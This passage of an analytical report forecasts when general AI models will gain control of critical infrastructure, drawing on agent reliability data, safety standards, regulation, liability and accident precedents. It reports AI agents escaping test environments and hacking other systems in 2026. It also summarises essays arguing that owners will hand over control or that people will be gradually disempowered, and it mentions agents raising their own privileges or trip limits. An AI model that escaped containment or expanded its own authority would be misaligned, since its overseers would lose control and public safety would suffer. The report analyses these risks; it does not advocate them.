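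But the jobs probably aren't independent. METR reports that when GPT-5 attempted tasks close to its horizon, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, against about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

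Zhao also uses the repeated runs to question Hamilton's and Ord's reading of the curve. If every task had a constant failure rate but some tasks were harder per minute than others, the hard ones would produce most of the early failures, and agents would seem to become less likely to fail as they go on. The curve alone isn't enough to tell this from a real decline. In METR's original set of tasks, and under assumptions that the data can't verify, the repeated runs of five leading models are evidence against a failure rate that declines or stays constant within a task. In the newer set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Whichever explanation of the failures is right, the average success rate at each length is the same, so the calculation for short jobs doesn't change much.

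Clustering makes failures easier to manage in routine work. If an agent fails at the same few jobs every time, a utility can find them on a simulator and keep them for people. With independent failures at a rate of 1%, a nightly job would go wrong three or four times a year on unpredictable dates. But clustering is a problem in an emergency that nobody has rehearsed, because trying again won't help an agent that can't do the job. It also means that a hundred utilities using the same model could all have failures on the same jobs.

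### Whether software results carry over

METR's tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can usually score the result. METR expects horizons in other fields to differ by orders of magnitude and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update also included work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

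Control-room work includes tasks that are easy to score and tasks that are hard to score. A power-flow program can check a switching plan in seconds, so progress on software tasks probably carries over quite well to making such plans. Deciding whether an odd reading means a broken sensor or a broken pump is harder to score, because the answer may not be known until someone opens the pump. AI agents can also practice much less on such decisions. However, much of an operator's work follows written procedures, and METR deliberately left that kind of work out of its tasks.

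Converting a time horizon directly into a failure rate can be misleading, as the results for people in METR's tests show. In the 2025 data that Ord used, skilled people succeeded on about half the tasks that took around an hour and a half. If failures occur at a constant rate, that is 0.46 per hour, or about 18 times the rate calculated for the best AI models on a different set of tasks. But grid operators don't make a serious mistake every two hours. The people METR tested were working on unfamiliar problems with little context, while operators do familiar jobs on familiar equipment. The horizon measures how hard a new project an agent can complete, and an agent's error rate in familiar work could be far lower, as it is for people.

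A failed task may cause no harm. An agent working continuously at the calculated rate of 0.026 failures per hour would fail at about 225 tasks a year. If a checker stopped 90% of those failures and 1% of the rest were dangerous, there would be one dangerous error about every four and a half years. If the checker stopped only half, there would be slightly more than one a year. These percentages are invented, and the grid experiments don't measure them, but they matter as much as the time horizon does. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, also warn that an agent's mistakes can accumulate as it acts on its own earlier results, and can spread when several agents work together.

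### How often operators make mistakes

Measured error rates for operators are scarce, because control rooms record accidents much more reliably than harmless slips. Safety analysts therefore use estimates that combine limited data with expert judgment. SPAR-H, a method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, starts from an error rate of 1 in 100 for a diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for an action. Analysts then multiply the rate by factors for the conditions, such as 5 for extreme stress and 10 for barely adequate time. Together, these two factors raise the chance of a wrong diagnosis from 1% to 50%.

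If the software results carried over fully, a current agent would be roughly as reliable as a human operator. For a diagnosis that takes a person ten minutes, the agent's failure rate would be 0.4% under the constant-rate model and 3.2% under the Weibull curve, compared with SPAR-H's 1% for the operator. For a one-minute action, the agent's rates would be 0.04% and 0.8%, compared with 0.1% for the operator. The agent would therefore fail either less than half as often as the operator or three to eight times as often, and we can't tell from the data which curve is right.

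Stress and time pressure might favor the AI agent, which doesn't panic and can read a hundred alarms quickly, but emergencies are also when sensors fail and the software's model of the network no longer matches the real one. Human operators can also often correct a slip once they notice it, before it matters, and an error rate doesn't measure this. Ord suggested that a better ability to recover from earlier mistakes might explain why people's success rates fall more slowly than AI agents' as tasks get longer.

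### What protection systems have to achieve

The requirements for protection systems are much stricter. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sets four safety integrity levels, each with a limit on failures. For equipment that has to act no more than once a year, the limit is on its chance of failing when called upon. For equipment that has to act more often or continuously, the limit is on the number of dangerous failures per hour.

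| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when called upon | Dangerous failures, if needed often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 per million to 1 per 100,000 hours |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 per 10 million to 1 per million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 100 million to 1 per 10 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 per billion to 1 per 100 million hours |

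An agent that fails 0.026 times per task-hour fails about 2,600 times as often as even the loosest hourly limit allows, which is one failure in 100,000 hours. Closing that gap would take 11.3 doublings, or 41 months, and reaching the minimum for level 3 would take 18 doublings, or 65 months. These estimates overstate the time needed by counting every failed task as dangerous. They probably also understate it by assuming that the trend holds far beyond anything METR can measure.

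Good reliability figures wouldn't be enough to meet the standard. Most software failures come from design mistakes and recur under the same conditions, so the standard also regulates how engineers specify, write and test the program. Its 2010 edition recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at levels 2 to 4. A language model with billions of learned parameters has no design that an inspector could check line by line.

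Slow responses rule out some uses, even for an agent that never makes a mistake. The fastest model in the Grid-Agent tests took nearly six seconds, while a relay has to respond to a short circuit within a fraction of a second. An agent that slow might still be fast enough to stop a tank from overflowing.

### Replacing the operator or the protection system

The standard that applies depends on whose job the agent takes. An operator's dangerous error triggers the protection system, and an accident follows only if that system also fails. If the error and the failure are independent, the accident rate is the rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the chance that the protection system fails.

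Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew makes a dangerous error once every ten years and that protection fails 1 time in 200. An accident then happens about once in 2,000 years. If an agent replaces the crew and makes one dangerous error a year, accidents become ten times as frequent, or about one in 200 years. The owner could accept this, restrict what the agent may do, or buy protection that is ten times as reliable. The agent doesn't have to meet IEC 61508's limits for protection, but its errors reduce the safety margin that protection provides. If the agent makes more than one dangerous error a year, the protection has to meet the standard's stricter hourly limits.

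Under the standard, an owner's calculations can't use a dangerous failure rate lower than one per 100,000 hours (about 11 years) for a control system unless engineers designed it as safety equipment. Conventional controllers already operate under this limit, and an agent working above an independent protection system would fit into the same calculation.

If the agent instead replaces the protection system, it has no backup and must meet the limits in the table by itself. An agent with level 6 authority could create a similar situation by accident. If it misread a pressure gauge, raised the trip limit to match and kept the pump running, one mistake would defeat both barriers. The chance that protection fails would no longer be 1 in 200, and accidents could become nearly as frequent as the agent's errors.

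Some operator mistakes, such as disconnecting a hospital, have no safeguard to catch them even today. For these mistakes, an agent has to be at least as careful as the people who do the job now.

The two roles also differ in how much testing they require. To show with 95% confidence that an agent gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 routine jobs wrong, a utility needs about 3,000 different jobs in a row without an error, which a good simulator could run in days. Showing that a system has fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours takes 30 million hours without one, or about 3,400 years on a single machine. A vendor might replace the model several times within a year, and the earlier hours might not count for the new model. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez ran each combination of model and instructions 45 times. Even 45 successes would not have ruled out a failure rate of about 6%.

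## Weighing rules, liability and accidents

Even if an AI agent tests well, the owner of a pump has to grant it authority over the pump, and in some sectors a regulator, an insurer or a court can block or delay that. Official documents on AI in control rooms contain both rules that carry penalties and advice that owners may ignore. A forecaster who counts both as barriers will predict a later date for adoption than the actual one.

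### What the agencies advise

The strongest official statement against language models in control rooms is in the December 2025 guidance whose Purdue table placed them mostly on office networks. CISA and its partner agencies wrote that such models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because they may be too unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The agencies define safety as physical safety, so the statement clearly covers shutting down an overheating boiler, but much less clearly covers choosing which pump fills a tank overnight.

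The agencies give milder advice on ordinary control. They say owners should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They also prefer designs, such as one-way links, that send data out of the plant without giving the AI lasting access back in. Yet they explain how to supervise AI that is "actively updating control logic", so they evidently expect some owners to go further.

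In May 2026, six agencies from five countries, including Australia's national cyber security center (ASD's ACSC), published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organizations to use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and to have a person approve any high-impact action in advance. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Agents should never change their own privileges, which rules out level 6. But the agencies also observe that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors". The guidance covers IT environments and refers readers to the December 2025 document for governance in OT.

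### Comparison with the air gap

Siemens recommended an air gap in 2011, the same week one of its directors called the air gap a myth. The May 2026 guidance similarly restricts agents to minor tasks while acknowledging that they already support "mission-critical capabilities". In both cases the advice was a poor guide to what owners did. Neither Siemens nor the agencies could compel owners to comply, and CISA states that all actions under its guidance are voluntary.

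The differences matter more for a forecast. People who said a plant had an air gap were usually making a factual claim, which an inspector could disprove by finding a cable. The agencies are recommending how much authority to grant, and an owner who grants more does not disprove a recommendation. Many owners also treated isolation as permanent, whereas the agencies tie their advice to the current state of the technology. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend "graduated autonomy", in which an organization expands an agent's access as evaluations justify it and reduces it after failures. They ask for particular caution until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

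A later edition that allowed more autonomy would therefore follow from the agencies' own reasoning, not break a promise. The two documents should get less than full weight in a reference class of separation assurances. They are better evidence of what a cautious owner will do in 2027 than of what any owner will do in 2035.

Companies can still face pressure to follow voluntary advice. A utility can write it into a purchase contract, an insurer can ask whether a customer follows it, and a lawyer can cite it to a jury after an accident.

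### The EU's high-risk category

The EU AI Act, which is legally binding, classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it to be a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act allows such systems, but the provider must manage their risks, test them, and design them so that people can oversee and stop them. Level 4 is compatible with the Act because a person doesn't have to approve each action. Level 5 with an empty control room would be harder to defend.

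These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force moved the date for infrastructure systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules has until August 2, 2028. The dates were delayed partly because the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards.

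The delay may bring some deployments forward, because a system on the market before December 2, 2027 is exempt from the duties unless someone substantially modifies it afterward. Systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption may not last long for a general AI model, because vendors replace their models often and a replacement could count as a substantial modification.

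The category is also narrow. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. This excludes systems used only to improve efficiency, reduce cost or provide cybersecurity. A member state must also have designated the operator as a critical entity, so the same software could be high-risk at a large water company but unregulated at a small one.

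McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) lists examples from the draft. Software that monitors grid data for signs of instability or adjusts traffic lights is high-risk. Software that forecasts demand to optimize a grid is not, provided that other systems handle safety. The Commission also excludes AI that optimizes a communications network, so an agent that reconfigured mobile base stations without approval could settle the main question without being classified as high-risk.

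An agent that runs pumps to save energy is harder to classify. Its purpose is efficiency, which suggests that it is not high-risk. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes a second test, which covers any system whose failure would endanger health, safety or property, whatever its purpose. For infrastructure, the Commission's draft puts more weight on the protective function and takes into account whether a backup would prevent the harm. On that reading, an agent working above an independent protection system has a good chance of not being classified as high-risk. The draft could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

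The provider of an infrastructure system assesses its own compliance and doesn't need an agency's advance approval, so the wait is only as long as the paperwork takes. A national market surveillance authority can temporarily waive the assessment for exceptional reasons, such as protecting key infrastructure. A provider can also exempt its own system by showing that it does only narrow or preparatory work, but adding a human approver isn't enough to exempt it. Infrastructure systems are listed in national registers rather than the public EU database, so a forecaster may get no advance notice of them.

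### Grid security standards and the cloud

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and FERC approves them for the United States. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards sort control systems into low, medium and high impact. Nearly all of these standards predate generative AI, and they neither endorse nor prohibit it, as Energy Central points out. They obstruct its use indirectly because they hinder the use of cloud services, where the most capable models run.

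Folkerth (2026) explains in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* that the standards require a utility to identify and protect particular devices behind a network perimeter, but a cloud service isn't tied to particular devices. More than 100 requirements and sub-requirements on medium- and high-impact systems call for evidence that a utility can't get from a cloud provider, according to Energy Central's *What cloud risks does CIP need to address*. Alrich writes in *Waist deep in the Big Muddy* that larger utilities that monitor or operate the grid from the cloud therefore risk violating many of these requirements.

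Changing the standards is slow. NERC's *Standard Authorization Request* (2024) records that two industry representatives asked for cloud rules on July 25, 2023. The drafting team, which includes Folkerth, spent January to August 2025 trying to fit the cloud into the existing standards and found that this would take too many changes. It then began a separate series that utilities could adopt one system at a time. In March 2026 the team was aiming for a first ballot in September. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026) reported in August that none of the new standards had been adopted and that a ballot was likely later in the year.

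FERC must then approve them. It took about a year to approve NERC's standard on monitoring inside control networks, submitted in June 2024. If the ballot succeeds in early 2027 and FERC's review takes about as long, cloud control would be allowed at large utilities in 2028 at the earliest. Until then, NERC's regional bodies can grant technical exceptions only where a requirement provides for them. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) notes that the Energy Department's cloud security profile of December 1, 2026 is voluntary, so it doesn't change this.

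A utility can avoid the problem by running a model on its own computers. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), slides from a US national laboratory, interprets the rules as allowing no cloud service and proposes a language model that can run on a laptop. The cloud rules therefore restrict where a model runs and, indirectly, how capable it is, but not what it may do. A separate NERC standard requires certified human operators at the main control desks, but it wouldn't obviously prevent a certified operator from supervising an agent at level 4.

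Smaller companies have more freedom. Folkerth reports that some already run their generating plants from cloud-based control centers and are growing past 1,500 megawatts, the threshold for medium impact. Competitive generating companies like these have the strongest economic reasons to adopt AI control early. If one gives an agent authority while still under the threshold, the cloud problem won't stop it.

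### Reactors and aircraft

US nuclear regulations come closest to prohibiting AI control outright. Only a licensed operator may manipulate a reactor's controls, and one must be present at the controls whenever the reactor is running. An AI model can't hold a license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can grant exemptions or amend a plant's license. An ordinary amendment takes about a year, and one for novel technology takes longer. Duke Energy first applied in 2005 to install a digital protection system at its Oconee plant in South Carolina, withdrew the application, applied again in January 2008 and received approval in January 2010.

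But the commission doesn't license every reactor. The Energy Department, which is funding Prometheus, authorizes reactors at its own laboratories, including the MARVEL microreactor in Idaho. It could permit a demonstration of AI control years before a commercial plant gets a license amendment, though a test reactor that supplies no customers wouldn't settle when general AI models will be granted control over critical infrastructure.

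Aviation has a similar approval process. The FAA can issue special conditions for a new design, as it did for the 787, or exempt a company from a rule. It asks companies to request exemptions at least 120 days ahead. Approving a whole aircraft takes much longer. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX, a revision of an existing airliner, in January 2012 and received it in March 2017. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA proposed starting with lower-risk uses and treated models that keep learning in service as a separate problem from models whose behavior is fixed. But the FAA both operates and regulates air traffic control, so it could give its own planning software a larger role without an outside license.

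### Water and the states

American water utilities face no equivalent of the CIP standards. The Environmental Protection Agency told states in March 2023 to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water associations sued. States require water systems to have certified operators, but a small system's operator may be on call at home.

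Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) is the clearest example of a state law on AI-controlled infrastructure. It requires anyone who deploys an AI system that controls all or part of a critical facility to write a risk management policy that takes recognized standards into account. They write the policy after deployment, don't need the state's permission, and can use a plan prepared under federal requirements instead. The act is designed to protect the use of computers, and it makes it harder for the state to restrict computing in the future. Since it requires only paperwork from deployers, it probably won't delay deployment.

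California has more AI laws but no general barrier to AI control either. SB 896, from 2024, directs the state's emergency agency to study the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure. SB 53, in force since January 2026, places duties on the developers of the most powerful models, not on the utilities that use them. SB 833, a bill introduced in 2025, concerns human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, but it would place duties on state agencies and wouldn't directly bind private electric companies or city water departments.

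### Insurance and liability

Insurers can stop a deployment that regulators would allow by declining to cover it. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI, which presumably includes a flood caused by an agent opening the wrong gate. An underwriter can leave the exclusion out or sell the cover back at a higher price, usually at the yearly renewal. The exclusions could therefore disappear within a year if losses stay low, or spread as quickly after one expensive accident.

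Small towns often can't absorb uninsured losses that a large utility could, so an insurance exclusion is most likely to deter them, even though they have the most to save per customer.

In many US states, a utility's terms of service protect it from customers' claims over an outage unless it was grossly negligent. After the 1977 New York blackout, a jury found Consolidated Edison grossly negligent, and the state's highest court upheld the verdict in 1981. If a utility let a language model make safety decisions after agencies in seven countries had advised against it, plaintiffs would have good evidence of gross negligence. Liability for fires can be much stricter. California's courts hold electric companies responsible for fires that their equipment starts even when the companies weren't negligent, and wildfire claims drove PG&E into bankruptcy in 2019.

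A revised EU directive on product liability moves some of the risk to vendors. It covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. This gives vendors more reason to keep human approval as the default setting. Only a legislature, or a customer by contract, can exempt an operator from liability in advance, and an owner may wait years for a court to settle who pays.

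| Barrier | What it can stop | Who can grant an exception | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' guidance | Nothing by itself | None needed | None |
| EU AI Act | Systems that fail the high-risk duties, from December 2027 | National authority, for exceptional reasons | No advance approval; time for the provider's own assessment |
| NERC CIP standards | Most cloud control of medium- and high-impact grid systems | NERC's regional bodies, in limited cases; FERC approves new standards | Over 3 years so far for cloud rules |
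| Nuclear licensing | Control of a commercial reactor by anyone without a license | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 1 year; 2 or more for novel systems |
| Aviation certification | AI in an aircraft's systems | FAA | Months for an exemption; about 5 years for the 737 MAX |
| Montana's act | Very little | None needed | None; the policy comes after deployment |
| Insurance exclusion | Deployments the owner can't afford to leave uninsured | Underwriter | Yearly renewal |
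| Liability | Deployments whose possible losses outweigh the savings | Legislature, or a customer by contract | Years, after an accident |

The binding barriers are strongest for reactors, aircraft and large grid operators, and weakest for small water systems, small generators and communications. They therefore delay the typical operator in the strict sectors much more than they delay the first operator in any sector to give a general AI model control.

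### The 737 MAX

Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later, on March 13. The FAA lifted its order on November 18, 2020, after 20 months. European regulators cleared the aircraft after about 22 months, and Chinese airlines didn't carry passengers on it again until January 2023, nearly four years after the grounding.

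After the accidents, Boeing put narrower limits on MCAS but didn't return its task to people. The software now compares two sensors, acts only once each time they indicate a problem, and never pushes the nose down harder than pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls. Regulators also required wiring changes and simulator training for pilots. An accident involving an AI agent could end the same way, with the owner restricting the commands the agent may send while leaving it at level 4.

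In November 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft. It restored part of that authority in September 2025, almost six years later, whereas regulators took less than two years to accept the repaired software.

### Cruise and Waymo

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24 and accused it of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless operation nationwide and later admitted giving federal regulators a false report.

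Cruise lost its permits only 11 weeks after winning permission to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. It returned to a few cities in 2024 with people behind the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December, less than 14 months after the suspension, and the driverless service never resumed.

Cruise's competitor Waymo kept operating. On March 1, 2024, about four months after Cruise's suspension, California regulators allowed Waymo to expand its paid driverless service to Los Angeles and more of the Bay Area. Forecasters should have expected a long setback for Cruise but only a short one for robotaxis in California as a whole.

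### AI agents outside their test environments

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked the companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

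Those reports describe questions and planned investigations, but no order withdrawing a model. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this sort of testing. If they are right, the Commission may have no case. If it does have one, it could restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market, a power it has held since August 2, 2026. That would affect not only the two companies but every utility that relied on the model, including those whose own agents had caused no problems.

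| Case | Authority withdrawn | How long | What restored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Permission to fly | 20 months in the US; nearly 4 years before passenger flights in China | Narrower limits on the software, new wiring rules and pilot training |
| Boeing | Issuing final certificates for the MAX | Almost 6 years | Partial return after an FAA review |
| Cruise | Driverless operation | Never restored | The owner gave up after less than 14 months |
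| AI agents, 2026 | None reported by early December | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### What an accident would do to a forecast

These few famous cases can't provide an average delay, but they suggest how widely a withdrawal spreads. Regulators grounded all 387 MAX aircraft then in service because they shared the same software. California's regulators let Waymo keep operating because its cars ran on a different system. General AI models are more like the MAX, since a hundred utilities might use the same model through the same vendor. A flood at one treatment plant could lead all of them to switch back to "ask the operator" on the same afternoon. Giving the model control again would only mean changing that setting, which is much easier than rebuilding an aircraft, so the pause could also be shorter.

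Honesty after an accident seems to matter too. Boeing's and Cruise's longest losses followed evidence that their statements to regulators couldn't be trusted. One expert believed that most American utilities using AI couldn't reconstruct what their agents did. A utility in that position might look evasive even if it was trying to cooperate.

In both transport cases, a regulator could suspend a permit. A small water utility has no permit for its agent, so the owner, its insurer or the local voters would have to decide whether to withdraw the agent's authority after an accident.

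An accident before any operator has granted level 4 could delay the first "yes" by a year or more, even if it involved AI in another industry. A later accident can't change the answer to the main question, which stays resolved even if the operator suspends the agent. Accidents can still affect the question about the typical operator until half the sector has adopted the technology, and by then there will be many more agents that could cause one.

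## Judging published forecasts and arguments

Most published writing about AI taking charge of important systems does not directly address when general AI models will be given control over critical infrastructure. Some of it predicts how fast institutions change or argues that owners will give up control because doing so is profitable. The forecasts with dates are mostly about accidents, weapons or superintelligence. Readers can still use these to estimate when control will be granted, but only after working out which event each one describes and what the forecaster gains from making it.

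### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow adoption in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to bring about large changes. They expect AI methods to improve faster than companies can build products from them, and products to appear faster than organizations can change how they work. They expect the longest delays where mistakes could do serious harm, because complex models are hard to test under every condition and regulators enforce caution. Their analysis does not cover military AI.

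In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. They also point to self-driving cars, which took over two decades because developers could expand road tests only as far as safety allowed, and to factories, where the gains from electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

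The factory example describes the typical adopter. Some factories installed electric motors long before the statistics changed, so a forecaster who expected the first installation to take 40 years would have been badly wrong. The list of 50 uses is limited in a different way, because it covers decisions about people, who may demand an explanation or sue. By contrast, learned controllers already adjust valves in chemical plants.

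Their medical example supports the opposite conclusion almost as well. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly depended on diagnoses doctors had made. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a reason adoption has to be slow. But hospitals were using the tool before anyone discovered how poor it was, so a safety-critical industry had adopted it faster than it could check it. The tool only advised doctors (level 2 on the authority scale), and hospitals might have been more careful if it had prescribed drugs.

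Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, later warned against confusing access to AI with serious use. In surveys by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. The same caution applies to State Grid's announcement that 27 subsidiaries use its Guangming model.

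### What slow adoption means for a control room

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect people to keep approving every action an AI takes. They think such approval usually either becomes rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe alternative. They prefer audits, live monitoring, automatic cutoffs at preset limits, and reversible actions. A utility that followed this advice would be at level 4, or at level 5 if nobody were watching.

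They also predict that a system will have to prove itself in less critical work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. For tasks that need superhuman speed, such as parts of reactor control, they expect narrow automatic tools, with people in charge overall. Someone could accept all of this and still think a small water utility will probably grant a general AI model level 4 authority by 2035. The thesis gives much stronger reason to expect the typical operator to wait a long time.

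### What 2026 has added

The best new evidence for slow adoption is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which Narayanan also co-wrote. The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of office-style tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some of the agents' tools fail. Accuracy rose quickly over the period, but the study's overall reliability score improved only slightly.

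Part of that score measures consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its runs, its consistency is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, and four give 0.36. Five failures also give a score of 1, and a utility can plan around an agent that fails consistently. The agents coped well with failed tools but were more sensitive to reworded instructions. In a control room, such an agent might handle a dead sensor correctly but act differently when a new dispatcher phrases an order in an unfamiliar way.

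The slowdown was less severe on the more structured tasks, which simulated a customer service desk where agents issued refunds and changed bookings under a written policy. Reliability on those tasks improved moderately. Switching procedures are also structured, so this result may be the better guide to grid work, although it comes from only 26 tasks. The study also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

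Other evidence from 2026 counts against the slow view. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published by Asterisk in November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and their main opponents predicted that AI would mostly be a tool, and would not be capable of "operating autonomously for long periods", until it could match top people at virtually everything. Six months later, in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They had many criticisms, including that the "single prompt" was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted that the project added to mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no help.

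They don't see such progress as a problem for their thesis, because they think the limits on adoption lie outside the technology. Settling the matter therefore requires looking at what owners decide, not at benchmark results. By December 2026, no general model had been confirmed to hold level 4 authority in electricity, nuclear power, oil and gas or air traffic control. This fits the slow view, but it also fits most versions of the fast view, in which the handover is still some years away. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of finding no such case by now was 98% under the slow view and 85% under the fast view. Someone who started at 50% on each view should now put about 54% on the slow view.

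The thesis also does not cover attackers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI's dangers set it apart from earlier technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that their argument about slow adoption concerned the economy, and pointed out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organization to adopt anything. If an attacker's agent opened breakers, that would not count as AI being granted control, because no owner had given it permission, but repeated attacks could push owners toward faster automatic defenses.

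### The case that owners will hand over control

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* is an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. It appeared in a series that gives individual authors' opinions, not the institute's. The essay argues that a dangerous AI would not need to seize the power grid or the financial system because people would already have handed them over. In outline:

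1. AI makes a task cheaper, faster or more reliable, so owners connect it to their systems.
2. Owners pick the best model they can afford and switch when a better one appears, so the most capable models spread to the most places.
3. Owners who insist on understanding each decision lose to competitors who do not.
4. Each improvement becomes the new standard, which makes it very hard to go back.
5. A model powerful enough to threaten humanity will therefore already be running much of the economy and infrastructure.

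The main question resolves as soon as one owner connects a general model to critical infrastructure and stops reviewing its actions, whether or not AI ever becomes a threat.

There is good evidence that owners connect AI when it pays. The essay cites the AI that Google used to cut cooling costs in 2016, though its successor, which controlled the cooling directly, is a better example. But Google built both only for cooling, and the confirmed cases of level 4 authority at industrial plants also involve narrow controllers. General abilities such as writing contracts don't help a model run a distillation column. MIRI's essay describes a lasting patchwork of specialized models as possible but doubtful.

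The claim about competition is the weakest step when applied to infrastructure. In the essay's example, two investment firms use equally good AIs for day trading, but one has a team that studies each recommendation while the other follows them blindly. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. A city usually has only one water utility, so it won't lose customers to a rival if an operator spends a minute checking each pump start. The example fits companies that trade power from batteries much better. The example also depends on the AI already being more reliable than people, which nobody has shown for control rooms.

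To show how hard it is to go back, the essay recalls that after Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and danger, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. But withdrawing authority from one company's agent is much easier than switching off something everyone uses. Regulators grounded every 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and a utility could withdraw its agent's authority as quickly if it still employed people who knew how to run the pumps.

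### Gradual disempowerment and resistance

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument of the same kind. Economies and governments have served people's interests fairly well, partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose much of their influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want. Drift in one system can worsen drift in the others until people can no longer reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms into delegating decisions to AI, because firms that keep strict human oversight would fall behind.

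Control room operators have this influence because they can refuse an unsafe order or go on strike, and they lose it once the utility can run without them. But the paper gives no dates and is not specifically about infrastructure, and its claim about competition, like the day-trading example, is weak when applied to monopolies.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) raises a different objection, that this and similar scenarios include only feedback that speeds up the loss of control and omit the resistance it would provoke. What people believe about a technology affects what happens to it, much as a sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to. If residents believe that an AI will poison their water, the city council may cancel the project no matter how well the AI performed in tests.

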